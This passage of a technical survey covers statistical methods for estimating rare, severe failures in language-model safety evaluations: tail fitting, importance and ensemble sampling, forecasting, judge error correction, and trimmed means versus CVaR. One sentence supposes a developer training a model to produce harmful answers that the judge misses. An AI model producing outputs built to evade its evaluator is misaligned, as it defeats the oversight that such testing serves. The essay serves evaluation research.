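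Zhou then converted each probability *p* to its logit, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no ceiling. The curve now fitted all four models at the 99% threshold, with tail indices between −0.18 and 0. Zhou calls these light tails the true ones, but a tail index depends on the scale. If logits have an exponential tail, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) have a power-law tail, so the same outputs are light-tailed as logits and heavy-tailed as odds. Converting to logits also cannot restore distinctions that the classifier failed to make. For example, the classifier scored three Mistral-Nemo completions between 0.995 and 0.998, though one contained a fictional threat of murder, another a football fan's complaint and the third a quoted argument.

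The remaining false positive appeared at only one threshold. At the 97% threshold, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 on the logit scale, their intervals did not overlap, and the pair met every condition except stability. No pair did so at 95%, 96%, 98% or 99%. Qwen's tail index, ξ, changed by more than 0.05 at nearby thresholds, so the stability rule excluded the result. This rule is strict because the 99% threshold leaves only 300 exceedances per model, which gives ξ a standard error of about 0.06, so chance alone could produce a change of 0.05.

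None of the six pairs passed. Five failed the requirement of equal means and CVaRs, so the result depended on the remaining pair, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. At the 99% threshold, their tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and the intervals overlapped. In Zhou's simulations with about 1,500 exceedances, the rules detected a true difference of exactly 0.10 only 46% of the time. The actual comparison had only 300 exceedances, below the study's own minimum of 500, because Zhou switched to the 99% threshold after seeing the data. By the sample-size formula, 300 exceedances are enough to detect a difference of 0.23. Zhou therefore describes the result as a failure to find a difference in one pair, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

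Zhou also tried a score with no upper limit, based on how improbable each completion was under another language model. The generalized Pareto curve did not fit any model's scores at the thresholds tested. The highest scores came from a mixture of program code, website boilerplate and other odd text, which a single smooth tail describes poorly. So far the rules have accepted a difference only in simulated data. They are still useful because each of the three false positives could easily have been mistaken for a finding.

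### Severity slopes at equal error rates

Wang reached a more positive conclusion in *ERRORQUAKE* by fitting a simpler curve to each model's factual errors. The curve comes from seismology, where it describes how earthquakes become rarer as their magnitude increases. If *N*(*m*) is the number of errors of severity *m* or more, then

$$\log_{10}N(m)=a-b\,m$$

and each extra point of severity divides the number of errors by 10^*b*. This is an exponential tail, with ξ equal to zero and σ equal to about 0.43/*b*. The slope *b* therefore measures how steeply the tail falls, and a low *b* alone does not make a tail heavier than exponential.

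The 21 models form 210 pairs. Wang counted the pairs whose error rates were within five percentage points of each other but whose 95% intervals for *b* did not overlap. Wang had set a target of at least three such pairs in advance, and found 31 with LLM judges' scores and 85 with human scores.

The figure of 85 is hard to assess. The human raters scored only 519 answers from 15 models, or about 35 per model, and 15 models form only 105 pairs. The paper also refers to human scores for 186,521 answers, but the appendix it cites does not describe how those scores were produced.

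Another problem with both counts is that the slopes are often fitted to different parts of the scale. For each model, Wang's procedure chooses the cut-off above which an exponential curve fits best. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a slope of 0.60, fitted to all 5,548 of its errors. Its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.1, has a slope of 0.94, fitted to 131 errors of severity 2.5 or more. When Wang used the same cut-off for both, the slopes differed by only 0.006. When all models share one cut-off, 22 to 38 pairs differ at cut-offs from 1.5 to 2.5, but only two pairs differ at 3.0, which the scale defines as a major error.

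This can be misleading, as in the comparison Wang highlights between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which have equal error rates. In Wang's judge-scored counts, both models make about 4,260 errors of severity 3 or more per million queries, and Ministral-14B makes more errors of severity 2.5 or more (18,291 against 11,028). Yet the slopes, 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral, suggest that DeepSeek's errors are severe much more often.

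Direct counts support Wang's general claim better than the slopes do. Among pairs of models with similar error rates, 58 had significantly different rates of errors at severity 3 or more, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. Models with similar error rates can evidently differ in how often they make severe errors, provided that the judges can recognise such errors.

The LLM judges were less consistent than human raters and often overstated severity. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.37 for a single LLM judge and 0.55 for the average of two, compared with 0.66 for a single human and 0.85 for the average of three. A manual check of 340 answers that the judges had scored 2.0 found that about a third deserved 0 or 0.5. In a separate pilot with 100 answers, the judges scored eleven at 2.5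 or above, and the human rater agreed on two of them. However, human and judge slopes ranked 15 models in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.89. The judges may therefore exaggerate severity to a similar degree for most models, which would distort absolute counts more than comparisons between models.

Several of Wang's planned checks failed. When Wang merged the nine severity levels into seven, the new ranking of models by slope had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original, and with five levels it was 0.16. The reported link between size and severity also depends on the cut-off. Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, larger ones had lower slopes, with a correlation of −0.56. Fixing the cut-off changes the correlation to +0.84 at 1.5 and +0.79 at 0.5. Wang interprets the results to mean that larger models make fewer small slips but a higher share of fabrications,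 but the choice of cut-offs alone may explain the reversal. The two dense models with the lowest slopes, Gemma-2-27B and Seed-OSS-36B, are among the largest, and they are the only ones fitted from 0.5 upwards, where every model has a lower slope.

In another check, Wang fitted slopes to errors on easy queries and used them to predict how many errors of severity 3 or more each model would make on hard queries. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and was too low for the other 17. The slopes on easy and hard queries were similar on average, but hard queries produced more errors at every level of severity. A tail fitted to one set of prompts can therefore badly underestimate severe errors on a harder set, even if the tail's shape is right.

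### Sampling rare failures directly

An evaluator can also fix a prompt and a definition of failure and estimate how often the model fails on that prompt, rather than extending a curve. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests and showed that testing one answer per request can miss many failures. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, 1.6% of its answers were harmful, but when it answered each one 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

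Importance sampling finds such answers with fewer attempts. The evaluator samples from a proposal, a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the modification. Let *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) be the probabilities of an answer *x* under the original model and the proposal. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if a judge classifies the answer as harmful and 0 if not. From *k* sampled answers, the estimated probability of harm is

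$$\hat P=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

If the proposal gives an answer 100 times as often as the original model does, that answer counts for a hundredth as much. This weighting makes the estimate unbiased, as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the proposal gives harmful answers half the time, with the same proportions among them. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0002. In 500 samples from the proposal, about 250 answers would be harmful, and the estimate would be 250 × 0.0002/500, or 0.0001, with a standard error below 5% of the estimate. With ordinary sampling, there would be a 95% chance that 500 attempts included no harmful answer.

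Real proposals match the original less well. If a proposal tends to give harmful answers that the original would hardly ever give, and rarely gives the harmful answers that the original is more likely to give, a few samples get enormous weights and most estimates come out too low. Angell and colleagues reduced this risk by searching for the best-matching proposal and mixing the original model into it. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. The estimates they were compared against are imprecise at that level, since 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one such event on average. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators cannot use it on closed models, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the estimates.

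In the newest of these methods, weighted ensemble sampling, the original model generates all the text. Liu and colleagues start many answers at once and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the specified failure. They copy answers in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps the same total weight. The final weights of the failing answers add up to an unbiased estimate of the failure's probability.

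The grouping affects the estimate's noise but not its average. In one experiment on a small story-writing model, good grouping needed half as many samples as ordinary sampling, and poor grouping needed more than twice as many. Liu and colleagues compared average estimates over 40 runs with a reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. One of their better versions averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵, and the method of Angell and colleagues averaged 1.67 × 10⁻⁵. This does not establish which is more accurate, because the reference comes from about a million ordinary samples with only 13 failures, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. For both methods, the spread between runs was also larger than the estimate.

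Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues widened the definition by lowering a toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, and reused their existing samples. Importance sampling then gave a probability of 1.21 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the reference value of 2.89 × 10⁻⁴, because its proposal distribution had concentrated on answers that met the old definition. Most versions of the weighted ensemble came within about 2% of the reference value.

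### Extrapolating failure probabilities

A probability too small to measure by sampling can also be estimated by extrapolating a trend. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blended Qwen 3 4B with a less safe variant in varying proportions and measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share increased. Extending the line to a share of 100% gives an estimate for the original model. The method distinguished requests the model sometimes complied with from those it never did as well as ordinary sampling, using up to 30 times fewer answers. This result tests the method's ranking of requests more than the accuracy of its estimated probabilities. Unlike importance sampling, the method is not guaranteed to be unbiased, so if the true relationship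 is curved, more samples will not correct the error.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability *p* that a model's answer to each prompt in a small test set shows a given behaviour. They then forecast how high *p* would be for the most dangerous prompts in a much larger set. The forecast assumes that −log *p* for the most dangerous prompts shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

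Suppose the top 1% of prompts have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold step in rarity. This gives 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, for the top 0.01% and about 1 in 60 for the top 0.001%. In extreme value theory terms, −log(−log *p*) has a tail index of zero. Jones and colleagues estimated the trend by fitting a straight line to the ten highest values in the test.

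The same forecast gives the chance of at least one failure when each prompt receives one answer. This chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*) across all prompts, and it can be high even if every prompt has a low chance of failure. With 1,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, it is 63%.

For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of test sizes, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in safety testing, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a lognormal curve fitted to all the prompts.

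*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also describes the limits of these results. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because sampling many full answers to every prompt would have taken too much computation. The larger sets had at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests and came from the same source. Real attackers adapt their prompts to the model, which could make the true risk higher than the forecast.

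Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their own estimates of how often full answers are harmful. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest probabilities in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the split was random and each original request had 25 rewordings, so most of the original requests probably appeared in both parts. New requests would be a harder test, especially since harmless-looking changes of wording often shifted the probability of harm by several powers of ten.

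### From probability to severity

These sampling and forecasting methods measure how probable a failure is, but most ignore how severe it is. Angell and colleagues count an answer as harmful if the judge's score is at least 0.75 out of 1, so an answer that scores 0.75 counts the same as one that scores 1. Two models could be equally likely to give harmful answers by this definition and still differ greatly in the damage their worst answers would do.

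*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring severity because it uses a numerical score. Its method samples from several distributions, each tilted more strongly towards extreme scores than the last, and combines the samples with importance weights to estimate how often the model reaches each score. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million outputs were enough to study texts with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. Ordinary testing could not check a frequency that low. The model was a very small one that writes children's stories, and the scores measured the reading difficulty and probability of its text. An evaluator could use a severity score instead, if scoring millions of outputs were affordable and the judge remained reliable at the extremes.

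On a bounded scale, even a bare probability puts a limit on the severity of the tail. Suppose that sampling across a representative set of prompts showed that B scores above 2 on at most 1 in 100,000 outputs. Even if all of those outputs scored 100, B's 95% CVaR would be at most

$$2+\frac{98\times0.00001}{0.05}\approx2.02$$

The rule of three alone limits CVaR to 7.9. On a scale with no upper end, the same probability would put no limit on CVaR because, as Bahadur and Savage explained, an unseen failure can always be severe enough to outweigh its rarity.

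## Whether extreme scores should be removed from a safety comparison

Trimming 5% from each end discards the ten severe scores that give model A a higher mean than model B. Supporters of trimming argue that extreme scores are often scoring mistakes, that a comparison should reflect typical behaviour, and that a stable estimate is more useful than an unstable one. Opponents argue that the purpose of a safety evaluation is to find severe outputs, that a developer judged on a trimmed score has no reason to fix the outputs that trimming removes, and that total harm depends on the ordinary mean. For A and B, the choice depends mainly on whether the ten scores are correct.

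### How often a severe score is a mistake

When severe outputs are rare, even an accurate judge's flags are mostly false alarms. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's outputs are severe, and that the judge flags 90% of the severe outputs (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the others (its specificity). Among 100,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 severe ones and 999 of the 99,900 others, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, its specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

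Real deployments have had worse results than this. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 LLM judges that check the output of MagicSchool's AI tools for schools. Over six months the judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second judge did not confirm 94% of those failures. On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the original judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct. The team then narrowed most of the rubrics, chose a judge model for each type of failure and, for most types, required several runs of the judge to agree. The new setup raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct. It also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of severe failures, but the team had designed those cases to be unambiguous, so the result doesn't show how many subtler failures the new setup misses. Many of the 21 judges check teaching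 or writing quality, so the figures for serious harm could be different.

Judges also differ greatly. *AICompanionBench* (2026) had 20 models judge conversations between people and AI companions, and their false-positive rates on the harmless ones ranged from 3% to 90%. At a 3% rate, the share of real flags in the calculation above would fall from 8% to 3%. A 5% trimmed mean would still include some false flags from 19 of the 20 judges, because each wrongly flagged more than 5% of the harmless conversations. A single judge's reliability can also vary with the material. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which tested AI agents with long-term memory, between 29% and 100% of one judge's flags were correct, depending on the dataset and measure.

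*UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, seems to point the opposite way. It found that three of its four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. For Fanar, an Arabic-focused model, the ratio was twenty to one. These ratios depend on how common violations are, however. If half of all outputs were severe, the judge in the calculation above would miss ten violations for every false alarm, but at a rate of 0.1% it would raise about 100 false alarms for every miss. Trimming the highest scores does not correct misses, because an overlooked failure has a low score. One of the benchmark's judges also had a safety filter that disproportionately refused to rate violations, which unintentionally trims the worst outputs.

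Random mistakes are unlikely to explain A's ten scores of 100, because B has none. If the judge flagged 1% of harmless outputs from any model, the chance that it flagged none of B's 1,000 would be about 0.004%. If outputs from both models were equally likely to be flagged, whatever the rate, the chance that all ten flags fell on A would be about one in a thousand.

All ten could still be mistakes if something about A's style misleads the judge. In *SARSteer* (2025), which tested a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, a human check of 500 outputs found that the judge had made 43 false alarms and three misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then added harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger. A judge like this would give worse scores to a model that explains its refusals than to one that refuses in a single sentence.

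### Correcting for the judge's errors

Trimming is a crude remedy for false alarms when an evaluator can measure how often they occur. Let θ be the true share of severe outputs, *q*₁ the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. The share of outputs that the judge flags is then

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, this differs from θ when the judge is imperfect, unless its two kinds of error happen to cancel. Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

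$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1-(1-\hat q_0)}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating *q*₀ and *q*₁ from a calibration set with human labels. It gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both, and a way to divide the labelling effort that narrows the interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimate's distribution in large samples.

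For rare harms, the correction depends heavily on the judge's specificity. The judge flagged 1% of A's outputs. With a sensitivity of 90%, A's corrected rate is zero if the specificity is 99%, 0.56% if it is 99.5%, and 1.11% if it is 100%. A calibration set with 1,000 harmless outputs would measure a specificity of 99% to within about 0.6 percentage points, which isn't precise enough to distinguish these cases. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 38,000 human labels. For B, a specificity of 99% gives an impossible corrected rate of −1.1%, which suggests that the judge's specificity is higher on B's outputs. An evaluator therefore needs to calibrate the judge on each model separately.

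### Ten mistakes or ten real failures

In the running example, A's ten scores of 100 could all be mistakes, given to outputs that deserve a 2, or they could all be correct.

| | Ten mistakes | Ten real failures |
|---|---|---|
| A's recorded mean | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| A's recorded 5% trimmed mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A's true mean | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| A's true 95% CVaR | 2 | 21.6 |
| B's mean | 1.20 | 1.20 |
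| Model with less average harm | A | B |

An evaluator cannot distinguish the two versions using any statistic calculated from the recorded scores. Comparing trimmed means leads to the right choice of model in the first version, and comparing ordinary means does so in the second.

A person can check whether the ten flagged outputs are real failures by reading them, which takes less than two hours even at ten minutes each. The result may be mixed, and A would have the higher mean if at least three of the ten were real. If each flag had only the 8% chance of being real calculated earlier, three or more would be real about 4% of the time.

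The reviewer should not know which model wrote each output, and the ten should be mixed with ordinary outputs from both models. A review of the ten alone can only lower A's scores. Finding failures that the judge missed takes much more reading. If a person read 300 of B's outputs and found no severe failures, the true rate of severe failures could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three.

When a judge flags thousands of outputs, reading them all is impractical. The evaluator can instead read a random sample, estimate how many of the flagged outputs are real failures, and use that estimate to correct the mean. This keeps the real failures in the comparison, whereas trimming discards them along with the judge's mistakes.

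### Typical behaviour and stable estimates

Even if all ten scores are correct, someone might want to compare the models' ordinary behaviour. When a severe output would do little damage, such as in drafting text that an editor will check, the frequency of small errors matters more. Model A does better here by both the trimmed mean and the rank test.

An output that is rare among all outputs may not be rare in a user's experience. If 1% of model A's outputs are severe and the failures are independent, someone who uses A 100 times has a 63% chance of receiving at least one severe output. A trimmed mean describes A's typical output, but it can leave out these severe outputs, which are part of A's typical behaviour for a regular user.

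Trimming extreme scores makes a comparison more stable. The standard error of the difference between the models is 0.315 for ordinary means and 0.049 for 5% trimmed means. An evaluator would need about 40 times as many prompts to estimate the difference in ordinary means as precisely as the difference in trimmed means. A comparison whose result changes from one test to the next is hard to use in a purchasing decision or a safety rule, because each side can keep testing until it gets the result it wants.

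However, a precise estimate helps only if it estimates the right quantity. *Transformations, means, and confidence intervals*, a statistics note in the BMJ, gives an example with skewed laboratory measurements. The interval for the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of high values, runs from 0.45 to 0.49, while the interval for the ordinary mean is wider, from 0.48 to 0.54. The centre of the wider interval, about 0.51, lies outside the narrower one, so anyone who used the narrower interval to estimate the ordinary mean would probably get it wrong.

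### What the test is for and what it rewards

Most people who commission a safety evaluation want to know about severe outputs. Trimming removes those outputs, and readers who see only the trimmed mean can't tell whether there were any. This is a strong objection to using a trimmed mean alone, but it doesn't support using the ordinary mean. An evaluator who cares mainly about severe outputs should report how often they occur and how bad they are.

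Trimming also affects what developers try to improve. Suppose A's developer retrains it, so that 150 of the outputs scoring 2 improve to 0 and another 40 worsen to 100. A's ordinary mean rises from 1.98 to 5.60, but its 5% trimmed mean falls by a third, from 1.00 to 0.67. The developer could cause this unintentionally by repeatedly choosing the version with the lowest trimmed score.

Finance has a similar problem with value at risk, a quantile measure that doesn't reflect the size of losses beyond the quantile. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) opens with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The law applies to every measure in this comparison. A developer judged on CVaR, for example, could train a model to write harmful answers that the judge fails to recognise. A developer judged on a trimmed mean wouldn't need to deceive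 the judge, because trimming can remove severe outputs even when the judge scores them correctly. This objection to trimming is weaker when the developer never sees the score or doesn't use it to choose between versions.

### Total harm and the dispute over medical costs

Multiplying the ordinary mean by the number of uses gives the expected total, which is not true of the trimmed mean. Over a million uses, A would produce about 1.98 million points of harm and B 1.20 million. Using A's trimmed mean would give a total of only 1.00 million, because it leaves out the contribution of about 10,000 severe outputs.

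The weak point in this argument is its assumption that severity points can be added, which may be false. It treats one output scoring 100 as equal to fifty outputs scoring 2, and a judge's rubric rarely justifies such a ratio. The ranking of A and B is less sensitive to the ratio than the totals are, because A does more total harm than B whenever one severe output is more than 11 times as bad as an output scoring 2. That seems likely if a 2 stands for a careless remark and a 100 for usable instructions for a weapon.

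Medical statisticians have had the same argument about treatment costs, which can be added together. A few patients with complications make these costs very skewed, and researchers often responded by comparing medians, logarithms or ranks. Thompson and Barber (2000) argued in *How should cost data in pragmatic randomised trials be analysed?* that a health service needs to know the total budget, which is the mean cost times the number of patients. For one operation, the median cost was £523 and the mean £790, so a budget based on the median would be about a third too small.

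The choice of test could also change the conclusion. In a trial of treatments for back pain, the mean cost was £360 per patient for an exercise programme and £508 for usual care. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −£146 to £442, so the trial gave no clear evidence that the programme saved money. A rank test on the same data gave a p-value of 0.02. Thompson and Barber considered the rank test extremely misleading because it doesn't compare mean costs. In a review of trials, only half of those that reported statistical comparisons of costs had used methods that compare means.

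In replies published in the BMJ (2000), one reader called reliance on the mean of skewed data "counter-intuitive and clearly misleading", since the number of very expensive patients may differ elsewhere. Another pointed out that hospital payment systems had long excluded unusually long or costly stays to compare average patients better. The English health service published costs without these cases but listed the excess costs separately, which makes the trimming much easier to defend because a reader can still recover the total.

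A more technical objection is that even if the mean is the right target, the usual estimate of it may be unreliable. In *Assessing and comparing costs*, O'Hagan and Stevens (2003) argued that sample means and bootstrap intervals can mislead on very skewed data even when they are technically valid. This clearly applies to A, because its ten severe outputs supply half of its mean, and a count of ten has a standard error of about a third of its value. On an open-ended scale, the mean may also depend on failures more extreme than any in the sample. Conigliani and Tancredi, in *Semi-parametric fitting of cost distributions with tails based on extreme value theory*, warn that models which fit the data equally well can give very different means. For example, fifty exceedances are too few to reliably distinguish a tail index of 0.5 from one of 0.8, but with a fixed scale σ, the first implies an average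 excess of 2σ over the threshold and the second implies 5σ.

Mihaylova, Briggs, O'Hagan and Thompson (2010), in *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs*, treat the mean as the quantity that matters to policy makers. They recommend simple methods for large samples and checks on the assumptions for smaller ones, but warn that even thousands of patients may be too few when the data are skewed, heavy-tailed and full of zeros. They reject trimming because it treats high values as contamination, whereas high medical costs are usually real. According to *Impact of alternative approaches to assess outlying and influential observations on health care costs*, 5% of the US population accounted for almost half of health spending in 2009. Removing those people would cut average spending nearly in half.

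The medical argument against trimming applies only partly to harm scores. A hospital usually has records to support a large bill, but a score of 100 may result from one model wrongly scoring a refusal as harmful. Once a person has confirmed the severe scores, the argument applies in full.

### A theorem about robustness and tail risk

*Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) proves a theorem about the conflict between a financial risk measure's stability and its sensitivity to the tail. The paper starts with an example of 1,000 possible losses on a bank's portfolio. The 99% value at risk was $8.9 million, and the 99% expected shortfall (the paper's name for CVaR) was $9.3 million. Adding a single loss of $20 million would raise the expected shortfall by about 12% but hardly change the value at risk.

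They call an estimator robust if a small enough change in the distribution of losses causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates, for all samples above some size. To measure the change in the losses they use the Lévy distance between two distribution functions *F* and *G*:

$$d(F,G)=\inf\{\varepsilon>0:\;F(x-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\le G(x)\le F(x+\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\ \text{ for all }x\}$$

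If a share ε of the outputs gets new scores, this distance is at most ε, no matter how extreme the new scores are. If one in 10,000 of B's outputs instead scored a million on an open-ended scale, the distance from B's original distribution would be at most 0.0001, but B's 95% CVaR would rise from 2 to about 2,000.

The theorem covers measures that average the quantile function *Q*(*u*) with weights φ(*u*). The usual estimate of such a measure is robust exactly when the weights are zero close to both ends, *u* = 0 and *u* = 1. A trimmed mean meets this condition, while the ordinary mean and CVaR do not. The theorem also rules out a robust estimate of this kind for any subadditive measure, meaning one for which the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. Subadditivity requires weights that never decrease towards the worst outcomes, and such weights can be zero near the worst outcomes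 only if they are zero everywhere.

Cont and colleagues would rather give up subadditivity. They suggest averaging the quantiles between two levels, which leaves out the very highest losses. For model A, averaging from the 95% to the 99.9% level gives 20, close to its CVaR of 21.6. Averaging from 95% to 99% gives 2, the same as for B. Both versions are robust by the theorem, so a measure can be robust whether or not it detects A's failures.

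The theorem is also a weaker objection to CVaR on a bounded scale. Cont and colleagues proved that an estimator is robust if its target changes continuously over the set of distributions under consideration. CVaR meets this condition on a scale from 0 to 100, because changing 0.1% of the outputs can move the 95% CVaR by at most 2 points. The quantile can be the fragile measure here. If 1% of A's outputs are severe, the estimate of A's 99% quantile from a sample of 1,000 outputs will be 100 about 42% of the time and 2 otherwise.

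### How finance answered the theorem

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object to the definition of robustness. Two distributions can be close in Lévy distance and have completely different tails, so an estimator that meets the definition must be nearly insensitive to the tail. For example, the version of A with ten real failures is 0.01 away from the version with ten mistakes, and would be equally close if the failures scored a million.

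They propose distances that also count how far the scores move. One is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. Between the two versions of A it is 0.98. The 95% CVaR can change by at most 20 times this distance, so it is robust in the new sense. Krätschmer and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with an index of robustness that ranges from zero, for estimators fully sensitive to the tail, to infinity, for those that pass the original test. An evaluator still has to decide how much stability to give up for more sensitivity to the tail.

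Regulators may need a stable measure more than a firm measuring its own risk does. Kou, Peng and Heyde argue in *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords* (2013) that a measure imposed from outside should be robust to small changes in the data and to errors in the statistical model. The same would apply to an AI safety rule, since two laboratories testing the same AI model should reach the same verdict.

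*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (Kou and Peng, 2014) recommends using the median of the worst outcomes, called median shortfall, instead of their mean. At the 95% level, this equals the 97.5% quantile, which is 2 for both A and B. A's median shortfall would stay at 2 until 26 of its 1,000 outputs were severe, then jump to 100. Kou and Peng reply that expected shortfall (CVaR) can also hide a huge loss. On an open-ended scale, A's CVaR would still be 21.6 if one output scored 982 and the other 49 in the tail scored 2. Their point is fair for the size of the worst failure, but CVaR would at least show that A's tail is worse than B's.

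The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, chose expected shortfall over value at risk for measuring market risk. During its consultation, the committee had asked about "challenges in delivering robust backtesting", a question Ruodu Wang quotes in *Robustness of risk measures in aggregation*. Backtesting, which means checking forecasts against later losses, is harder for expected shortfall. Value at risk, the older measure, is still used, and *The conditional higher moment risk measure* (2026) describes both as cornerstones of current bank and insurance regulation.

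*Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* finds that a firm that minimizes value at risk generally makes choices that are fragile if the assumed distribution is slightly wrong, while a firm that minimizes expected shortfall generally makes robust ones. A trimmed mean could likewise lose much of the stability that makes it attractive once a developer optimizes for it, as the retrained version of A shows. Its rate of severe outputs is 5%, exactly the share that trimming removes from the top. In about 9% of new tests with 1,000 prompts, at least 60 outputs would be severe, and the trimmed mean would rise from 0.67 to about 1.76 or more.

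## Methods that estimate the bulk and the tail separately

A trimmed mean discards the tail, and a sample mean depends on whichever extreme scores the sample contains. An evaluator can avoid both problems by averaging the bulk directly, fitting a curve to the tail, and adding the two contributions to estimate the ordinary mean.

### A fitted curve for the tail

Peng (2001), in *Estimating the mean of a heavy tailed distribution*, proposed such an estimator for scores whose chance of exceeding *x* falls off like *x*^−α, with α between 1 and 2, so that the variance is infinite. The estimator uses the *n* − *k* lowest scores as they are and replaces the *k* highest with the average that the fitted curve implies:

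$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-k}X_{(i)}+\frac kn\,X_{(n-k)}\,\frac{\hat\alpha}{\hat\alpha-1},\qquad \frac1{\hat\alpha}=\frac1k\sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n}\log\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(n-k)}}$$

The estimate 1/α̂ depends on the highest scores only through their logarithms, which limits the effect of any single score. With *k* = 50, multiplying the top score by ten raises 1/α̂ by 0.046.

A Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 1.5 has a 95% quantile of 7.37, and the scores above that quantile average three times as much, or 22.1. The worst 5% therefore contribute 0.05 × 22.1, or 1.11, to the mean. The lower 95% contribute 1.89, which gives a mean of 3.00. If the evaluator takes the exponent to be 1.3 but keeps the same quantile and the same contribution from the lower 95%, the estimated mean is 3.49. With an exponent of 1.7, it is 2.79.

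An error of 0.2 in the exponent is normal for a test of 1,000 prompts, because the standard error of α̂ is about α/√*k*, or 0.21 with 50 tail scores. A 95% interval for the exponent would run from about 1.08 to 1.92, and the corresponding means run from about 2.7 to almost 7. Peng proved that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, with standard error

$$\frac{\sqrt k}{n}\,X_{(n-k)}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{(\alpha-1)^4(2-\alpha)}}$$

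The result here is 0.36, and three quarters of the variance comes from the exponent. The formula also implies a symmetric interval, although an exponent that is too low causes a much larger error than one that is too high.

Simulations show that these methods can need large samples before they perform as the theory predicts. Brahimi, Meraghni and colleagues (2012), in *A Bias-reduced Estimator for the Mean of a Heavy-tailed Distribution*, drew 200 samples from a distribution with exponent 1.5 and a true mean of 2.68. Peng's estimate averaged 3.37 when each sample had 500 scores and 3.12 when each had 1,000. Their own version reduced the bias, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean in only 44% to 83% of samples, depending on the exponent and the sample size. Some of their root-mean-square errors are smaller than the corresponding biases, which is impossible, so the exact figures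 may be unreliable.

### Borrowing information about the tail

Outside data on the tail can make the estimate much more precise. Taddy, Lopes and Gardner (2016), in *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions*, studied experiments in which eBay showed different versions of its website to random groups of users. In a typical group, fewer than 0.05% of users spent over $2,000 a week, but those users supplied 20% of the spending. Taddy and colleagues average all spending below a threshold *u* directly and fit a generalized Pareto distribution above it. If *n* of *N* users are above the threshold, the estimated mean is

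$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\left[\sum_{x_i<u}x_i+n\left(u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\right)\right]$$

where σ/(1 − ξ) is the average excess under the fitted curve.

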